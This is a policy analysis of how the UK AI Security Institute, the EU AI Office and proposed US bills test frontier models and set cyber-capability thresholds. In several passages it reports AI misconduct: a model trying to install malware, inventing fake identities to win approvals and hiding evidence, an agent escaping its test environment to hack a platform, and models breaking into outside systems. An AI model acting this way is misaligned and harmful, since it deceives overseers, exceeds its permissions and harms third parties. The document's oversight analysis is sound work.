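The institute's website lists it as part of DSIT, although the minister for AI now belongs to the Cabinet Office and a newer business and science department. Since no statute fixes the institute's role, ministers can presumably move or redirect it without asking Parliament, as Commerce can with CAISI. Asked by an MP about giving the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That works well for a medical device that contains AI, which a medical regulator can inspect, but badly for a model that can break into networks,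 which is dangerous before any regulated business has used it.

The institute has several links to Britain's security agencies. When the government renamed the institute, it announced that staff would work with the national security community and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency and the closest British equivalent of the NSA. In September 2025 GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete, who had not held that GCHQ post. The institute and the NCSC have also published joint advice on how defenders can use and prepare for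 advanced AI.

These are partnerships, and no known arrangement gives GCHQ a say in the institute's conclusions. But some of the partners also want to use the models, which creates a conflict of interest. The institute also works with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* describes this work as a sign of the government's growing interest in using AI for defence. The NSA has the same conflict, but it is stronger because the NSA runs the tests itself.

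Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and it usually gets models before their release. Its testers often work with versions that lack many of the restrictions in the public versions.

### The 2026 cyber tests

The institute started testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window. It moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles and then to simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

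In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved one before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the easier, apprentice-level puzzles, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

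The difference was much clearer on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In ten attempts, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had failed it.

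Models' cyber capabilities improved faster than the institute had expected. It measures progress by how long a human would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a threshold that officials take a year to negotiate could be badly out of date when it takes effect.

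The institute concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself. It later reached much the same conclusion about Kimi K3. The institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because the ranges lacked defenders and common security tools. The April failure on Cooling Tower also showed little about how the model would handle industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

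The test also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. So the test may understate what an attacker with more money could do, even if it exaggerates the danger to a well-run bank.

### Turning the results into a cut-off

A government that used The Last Ones as its threshold for cyber ability might give each model ten attempts. It could then cover any model that finishes at least once, or only models that finish at least five times. Both rules sound reasonable, but they differ greatly in which models they cover. The table applies them to the institute's results, including the Kimi K3 result from its joint test with CAISI.

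| Model | Completions in ten attempts | Plausible true success rate | Any completion | At least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–28% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2–40% | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 11–60% | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 | 11–60% | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 31–83% | Covered | Covered |

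In the spring, the any-completion rule would have covered all three models that had finished, counting the two versions of Mythos Preview separately. The five-in-ten rule would have covered only the newer Mythos Preview. The government's choice between these rules would matter a great deal to a developer selling GPT-5.5 and to a hospital worried about attacks.

The third column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the true success rates compatible with a small number of results. With only ten attempts, the intervals are wide, and those for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, judging partly by its completion of Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones alone are weak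 evidence for that.

Luck matters much more under some rules than others. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, which meets the any-completion rule, but only about a 15% chance of finishing five or more times, which the five-in-ten rule requires. If the government tested seven such models under the five-in-ten rule, it would probably designate at least one of them, even though all seven were equally dangerous. A model with a true rate of 60% would escape designation under the same rule about one time in six.

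More attempts don't simply make a test more accurate, because their effect depends on how officials have written the rule:

- Under the any-completion rule, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being covered after ten attempts and a 92% chance after fifty. The model hasn't changed, but the rule has become much stricter.
- If officials keep the requirement of five completions but allow 20 attempts, the model with a 30% success rate crosses the line about 76% of the time instead of 15%.
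- If they require completions in at least half of the attempts, 20 attempts reduce that model's chance of crossing to about 5%. Here the extra attempts do what people expect and make a lucky verdict less likely.

Opus 4.6's score of zero doesn't rule out a substantial ability, because a model with a true success rate of 26% will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, testers would need 29 attempts without a success. An official who wants proof that a model is below the threshold therefore needs many more attempts than one who wants proof that it is above.

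### The budget for each attempt

The score also depends on the token budget. For example, a model might finish The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, after 40, 70 and 90 million tokens. It would score 3 of 10 with a budget of 100 million tokens and 1 of 10 with 50 million. With 30 million, it would score 0 and trigger neither rule.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's study of this effect across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. The researchers gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model had levelled off, apparently because the attack was too difficult for it. The newer version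 of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

Extra tokens don't help much on every task. Nearly doubling the token budget added only about 0.3 percentage points on a benchmark of real software repairs, while ten times the usual budget added about 12 points on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so if officials fix a budget today, tests that use it will probably understate the abilities of later models by a growing amount.

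Feedback can also affect scores. On a difficult exam across many subjects, letting models submit repeatedly raised their scores by about 25 points if the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by about 9 if they didn't. In the cyber tests, the institute told models whether they had completed the task, which seems fair because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

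McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. This would be useful for setting a threshold because some attackers can afford to spend more than others. Scores at the low end show what a petty criminal might do with a model, and scores at the high end show what a foreign state might do. A government that worries mainly about criminal gangs could set its cut-off at a budget such gangs can afford, but it has to state that budget before the test. Otherwise whoever picks the budget also decides, perhaps without noticing, which attackers the threshold covers.

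The choice between the two completion rules also depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, which favours the any-completion rule. But failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders, so a model that fails nine times out of ten may be much less useful to a criminal than its best run suggests. The institute plans to test models on ranges with monitoring and real-time responses, which would help settle which rule is better.

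### What outsiders could check

Anyone can do most of these calculations because the institute published the number of attempts and completions, the average steps and the token budget. If it had announced only that Mythos Preview was "above the threshold", readers couldn't have seen how much that verdict depended on three runs out of ten.

Publication also lets readers catch misinterpretations, including each other's. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* took the April results to mean that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks on its own. But the institute hadn't tested it on hardened networks, and had said only that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported this correctly. A security manager who relied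 on the Help Net Security article might have felt safer than the evidence justified, but could find the mistake in a few minutes by reading the institute's original publication.

Outsiders still had to trust the measurements. The institute's April post gives totals and charts but not records of individual attempts, and Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so few people could repeat the test. Readers could dispute what 3 successes in 10 attempts means, but they couldn't check whether a fault in the simulated network had caused one of the failures.

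Those records can matter a great deal. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test, reported in August, in which a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented fake identities to get people to approve its actions, and then tried to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped after about an hour. The public knows about this behaviour because the institute chose to describe it, though no law required it to.

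### Whether dependence on developers softens the findings

An institute that needs companies to hand over their models has a reason not to upset them. Without falsifying anything, it could test for the dangers that a developer suggested, publish after the launch when fewer people were paying attention, or report what a model can do but not how easily its safeguards fail.

The institute's public findings look frank. In November 2026 it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Its test results for Mythos Preview were alarming enough for the government to cite them in its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*.

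This evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. The warning to Burnham was about the whole industry, so no single company had much reason to retaliate. A developer also may not mind a report that its model is very good at hacking. Anthropic, for example, was already saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

A harder test is whether the institute will publicly criticise one company's safeguards while that company wants to launch a model. Its first report on trends in AI, in December 2025, found that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they examined. They needed several hours to find a general jailbreak for a newer model, compared with minutes for an older one. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varied between companies, but doesn't name the weakest. One good reason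 to leave out the name is that a ranking would tell criminals which model to attack. But a tester worried about losing access would also leave it out, and the public can't tell which reason mattered more.

### Losing access to American models

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to get both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, but apparently not because the institute had offended the company. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

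Later that month, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

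On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the developers. He still said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

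The episode suggests that the US government has more power than AI companies over the institute's access to models, which critics who worry only about companies overlook. Even if the institute were willing to embarrass Anthropic, it could still never get access to the model because officials in Washington had objected.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in British policy. A legal right to test any model on sale in Britain would make the institute much less dependent on developers' goodwill. But it would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. Although Parliament could fine a company for selling an untested model to British customers, it couldn't easily make an American company export a model against the US government's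 wishes.

The United States doesn't face this problem with its own developers, so a US version of the institute could benefit more from a statutory right of access than the British one would.

### Measuring without a verdict

UK AISI doesn't approve or ban models, and it doesn't declare them safe or unsafe. The government described the December 2025 report as "not intended to make policy recommendations". One advantage of this restraint is that researchers can report that a model finished 3 of 10 attempts without having to defend a view about how much risk the public should accept. Different governments can also apply different cut-offs to the same results. Developers may also show the institute more, as they may with CAISI, because they have less to fear from it.

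The drawback is that somebody else has to act on the institute's findings, and nobody in Britain has a duty to. When the institute found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, no British rule made this a reason to delay or restrict the model. Ministers warned business leaders about the threat, which left potential victims to respond. The warning was sensible, but it is no substitute for deciding whether the model should be available and to whom.

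The institute is also only loosely accountable to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked to meet it in July and got no answer until September, when the institute proposed a date on which MPs would be away. This is a minor scheduling problem, but it shows that a body can publish a lot about AI models and still be difficult to question about its own work.

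The committee's report put defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps, ahead of access, and also listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or release. Ministers have so far mostly asked for cooperation. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans Narayan announced in October contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

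Burnham has since asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If those standards include specific capability levels, the institute will be proposing thresholds as well as testing models against them.

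## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It can demand information about a model, order the developer to let it run tests, and in extreme cases take the model off the European market. The threshold for its strictest supervision is in a public law, the EU's AI Act, so developers can read it in advance. Developers whose models cross this threshold must manage the risks of those models, but they still largely define for themselves how much risk is too much.

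### The definition in the Act

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

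Compute therefore only creates a presumption, which evidence about the model can overturn. This is better than a rule based on compute alone, because compute is only a loose indicator of danger.

The Act compares models with each other, though, instead of naming a dangerous level of ability. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model qualifies if it is one of the most advanced at the time or has an equivalent impact. A model that can shut down a hospital network could therefore stop qualifying when better models come out, even though it is no safer. The presumption limits this problem, since a model's training compute never falls, but the Commission could raise the compute threshold.

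When the Commission itself designates a model, Annex XIII of the Act requires it to consider the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, and numbers of business users and other users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Only the benchmark criterion is mainly about what a model can do, and the annex sets no qualifying score. Officials have to weigh the criteria case by case.

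The Commission must update the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments normally have three months to block. The 10^25 figure was unchanged in the text as of 27 July 2026, with no known change since. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, so it could write a public capability threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, into EU law, though it isn't known to have tried. Models' cyber abilities are improving so quickly that officials would have to update such a score often.

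### A model above the line and a model below it

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. The model will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 50. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs, so the two weeks would probably start long before day 50.

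The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the company to base this argument on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The company might show, for example, that the training went badly and the model performs no better than much smaller ones. But a company that notifies the Commission early has no finished model to test, so it would have to rely on forecasts. If the company doesn't persuade the Commission, the extra rules apply.

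Suppose another company uses better methods to train an equally capable hacking model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% below the threshold. The European Commission counts a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so the company still has to meet basic duties on documentation and copyright, but the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply.

On a strict reading, Article 51 covers this model anyway if it has high-impact capabilities, and the company should notify the Commission. But the company might sincerely believe that its model falls short, or prefer not to check carefully. If it does not notify the Commission, the extra rules will in practice apply only if the Commission notices the model and designates it. The company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only with new reasons and after six months, by which time it may have replaced the model.

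The European Commission recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 experts must agree if every seat is filled.

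The Commission doesn't have to investigate after an alert, but the panel gives scientists outside the government a formal way to challenge a model's classification, which the US order lacks.

### The developer's own risk tiers

A developer whose model has systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so the AI Office relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for this, a voluntary guide from 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply.

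The Code's safety chapter names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines its own tiers of risk. They must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

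This is where capability thresholds enter European law, and they resemble the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were already using. Suppose one developer adopts the any-completion rule for The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated network attack, and another adopts the five-in-ten rule. A model that finishes three of ten attempts is unacceptable to the first developer and acceptable to the second. Both rules define measurable tiers based on capability. The AI Office could object to the second developer's threshold, but the Act contains no numerical threshold it could cite.

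The AI Office can still demand a justification. Because it receives frameworks from several companies, it can ask one developer why it tolerates a risk that another does not. It can also test the model itself. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can require specific safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk. It could presumably do this even when the model is below the developer's own threshold.

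So the developer sets the cut-off, and the AI Office can overrule it in a particular case. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable power. But the developer's cut-off will stand unless the AI Office has enough evidence and confidence to challenge it. The developer also specifies much of the harm in detail and usually builds and runs the tests.

Most of the leading developers have signed the Code. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and has warned others to expect more requests for information. That gives companies a reason to sign, but it could also lead officials to examine a signatory's lenient tiers less closely.

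### Powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through the AI Office. It now has three main tools:

- Under Article 91, it can require documents and other information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information isn't enough or the scientific panel has raised an alert.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

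The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including source code and weights. The developer can't impose restrictions that would seriously impede the test, so the AI Office could presumably insist on a version of the model without the usual safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI get such versions only when developers agree to provide them.

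The Commission can also require a developer to switch off its logging during a test, which would help keep the tasks secret. This offers some of the protection that the NSA gets from a classified network, at much lower cost. It is less secure, because testers have to trust that the developer has stopped recording. It would probably be good enough for an unpublished puzzle, but not for a secret flaw in a power grid.

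In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. The US Commerce Department's suspension of Claude Fable 5 was similarly abrupt but was not based on a published standard. Neither the European provision nor the US letter suspending the model sets an end date for the ban.

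### The first requests for information

The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

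Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request. But Mondaq describes the power over general-purpose models as a power to require information, so a developer that ignored the letter would be taking a risk.

The safety questions followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Google also received a request, according to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*.

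On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could go further and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December, there was no confirmed report that the Commission had designated a model on its own initiative, fined a developer under these rules or restricted a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests may still lead to formal cases. So far there is evidence that the AI Office can get answers to its questions, but not that it can prevail in a dispute over a developer's risk tier.

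### Threat information, staff and access

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes AI systems that companies supply only for military or national-security purposes. The AI Office can still examine whether a commercial model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But it has no intelligence agency of its own and can't order a national one to share secrets, so it may not know how much a model adds to what foreign attackers can already do.

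The office also employs only about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, compared with about 200 at UK AISI, which doesn't have to enforce a law. Only some of the office's staff supervise the most advanced models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The EU was expanding the office in July, according to Fortune (2026), but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, still considers its staffing far too low.

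A legal right to inspect models doesn't guarantee access to them. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can threaten to keep a model out of Europe, but that threat is weak when the US government is already keeping it out.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether it covers models that escape from testing. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, and the Act does contain an exemption for such work before a model goes on the market. Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses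 control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The notification rule partly supports the Commission's position, because developers may have to report a model before they finish training it. But a duty to notify doesn't imply a duty to control the model during tests, and the exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position. That position is strongest when a new model builds on one that the company already sells in Europe, and weakest when a company keeps a model in its laboratory and has no plans to sell it in Europe.

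Officials may also hesitate to use powers they clearly have. The same EU official conceded that the bloc might hesitate to use them fully against American companies, since Europe depends on US technology. The Trump administration was already criticising Europe's digital rules when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law.

### Borrowing expertise

The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or through an open call, to test models for it. They must protect confidential information and declare their interests, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. Using outside experts would help with the staff shortage, although Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier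 models.

The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

National agencies could supply some of the missing threat information. Germany and France both have cybersecurity agencies that know what attackers are doing to European networks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. An agency could tell the AI Office which kinds of attack worry it most without revealing how it knows, much as the NNSA did with its nuclear indicators. But the agency can refuse, and its government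 may not want the other 26 member states to learn what it knows.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal that a developer had ignored a bad test result or changed a risk tier just before a launch. An intelligence agency watching foreign hackers might never learn about either.

### Reasons, appeals and the courts

A developer that disagrees with the Commission can find out why the Commission ruled against it. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file if they promise not to share it with the company.

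This arrangement answers part of the argument for secret thresholds. Outside experts could check whether a test was faulty without publishing its tasks or giving them to the developer's engineers. The same idea could work for the NSA's benchmark, though it would need stricter rules and security clearances. The European version also has gaps. The Commission can withhold especially sensitive documents in exceptional cases, and companies have no right to see its internal papers or those of the scientific panel.

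The developer can then go to court. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can also annul other decisions, including the designation of a model, if the Commission got the facts wrong, broke the rules or failed to give adequate reasons. They usually defer to officials on complex technical questions, so a developer would struggle to persuade them that a threshold of three completions in ten was better than one in ten. Cases can take years, and a court can suspend a decision in the meantime only if the developer shows that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

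Judicial review can be useful even when judges defer to the Commission. If the Commission restricts a model, it has to explain in writing why the remaining risk is too high, and companies and scientists can compare that explanation with later ones. Over time, these explanations would form a public record of how much risk is tolerated, which company frameworks mostly lack. The NSA's director can make a determination without leaving such a record.

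Legal rights also have drawbacks. A small regulator that expects a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies may avoid a decision it would have to defend, even when the decision is right. The rights also mainly protect developers. A company can challenge a designation or a ban, but a hospital that thinks the Commission has been too lenient would probably not have standing to sue.

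## Bills in Congress that would assign the job by law

Trump can take the job of setting the cyber threshold away from the NSA by signing another order. Several members of Congress have proposed assigning the job by statute, which would be harder to change, but they disagree about which agency should get it. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### The American AI Security Act

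The American AI Security Act would give the NSA far more power than it has now. Josh Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September and formally introduced it with Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and release plans.
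3. The NSA has 30 days to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review by another 30 days.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

This creates two thresholds. Commerce would decide which models enter the review, and the NSA would decide what has to change before they leave it. Commerce would normally have to publish its rules and take comments on them. The NSA would hold most of the power over releases, and it could make its judgements in secret, one model at a time. A developer might therefore know that its model was covered but not which abilities would lead to a recommendation.

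Commerce might not control the first threshold either. "In coordination with" usually requires more than asking for advice, and the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA shows how a duty to work together can become a veto in practice. If the Defense Department objected to a draft rule, Commerce might have to weaken it or wait.

Unlike Trump's order, the bill covers biological and chemical weapons, but the NSA knows much less about pathogens than about hacking. The NSA would have to borrow specialists from other agencies, which would need a reason to lend them during a 30-day review.

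Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. On the day Trump signed the order, he called it a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth", according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He denies that he wants to slow the industry down. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him saying the review is about deploying AI safely "with warning signs flashing red".

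In November he added that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right that few of them could test a model against secret software flaws today. But the government decides who gets a clearance, so Congress could fix part of this problem. His point also supports a government review more than it supports an NSA review specifically, since CAISI is part of the government and its agreements with developers already allow classified testing.

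### One model's route through the review

Suppose the bill has passed and a developer submits a model on 1 March. The first 30 days end on 31 March, and the NSA takes the extension, which runs to 30 April. On 20 April the agency reports that the model is very good at attacking hospital software, and it recommends blocking requests for help with such attacks from everyone except vetted users. The developer needs two weeks to build the safeguard and releases the model on 4 May.

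If the NSA is instead too busy to finish its examination, the developer can release the same model at the start of May, a few days earlier and without the safeguard. A developer with a dangerous model would therefore be better off if the NSA didn't finish in time.

It also matters who confirms that the safeguard works. If the NSA has to check it, the release could be delayed well past 4 May. If the developer checks its own work, a weak filter might formally satisfy the recommendation. A large enough change might also count as a substantial modification, which could start a new review.

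The NSA could easily miss the 60-day deadline. For example, it might have two teams that each need 45 days for a thorough review, while developers submit a model every 15 days. That is about 24 a year, which is plausible if modified versions count. The first two reviews would start immediately. The third and fourth models would each wait 15 days for a free team, so their reviews would end 60 days after submission, just in time. The fifth would wait 30 days and finish 15 days late, and the delays would keep growing after that.

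A third team would solve the problem in this example. Without one, the NSA could keep up by cutting every review to 30 days, but each model would then get a third less testing. On the earlier invented benchmark, halving the number of attempts moved a dangerous model from above the cut-off to below it. So the bill's deadline could weaken the test even if the NSA always met it. Releases also tend to bunch together, as in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both launched major models.

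The rule has a good purpose, though, because if a missed deadline blocked the release instead, the government could stop a model indefinitely by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Anthropic, which is suing the defence secretary, would be right to worry about this.

If the NSA missed a deadline, a better rule might let the developer release the model only to vetted hospitals, banks and security firms while the agency finished, much as Trump's order already describes for trusted partners. Congress could also make the NSA publish how many deadlines it misses, which would show lawmakers whether the agency needed more people without revealing any secrets.

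### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would rely much more on developers and private assessors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July after circulating a broader draft in June. Developers would have to assess their models' safety, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organisations that carry out these assessments, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

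The duties depend on a company's revenue and resources. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but a company's size predicts danger even less reliably than training compute does. A small company that built a very capable hacking model might face lighter duties than a large one with a mediocre model.

*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) focuses more than the NSA's programme on what a model does by itself. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A benchmark of hacking tasks could easily miss such behaviour.

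The bill doesn't give a government agency the routine job of setting a cut-off, and an auditor can only check a company against a standard that somebody has already chosen. The cut-off would probably come from the developer's own safety framework, as in the EU. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the June draft's defined terms.

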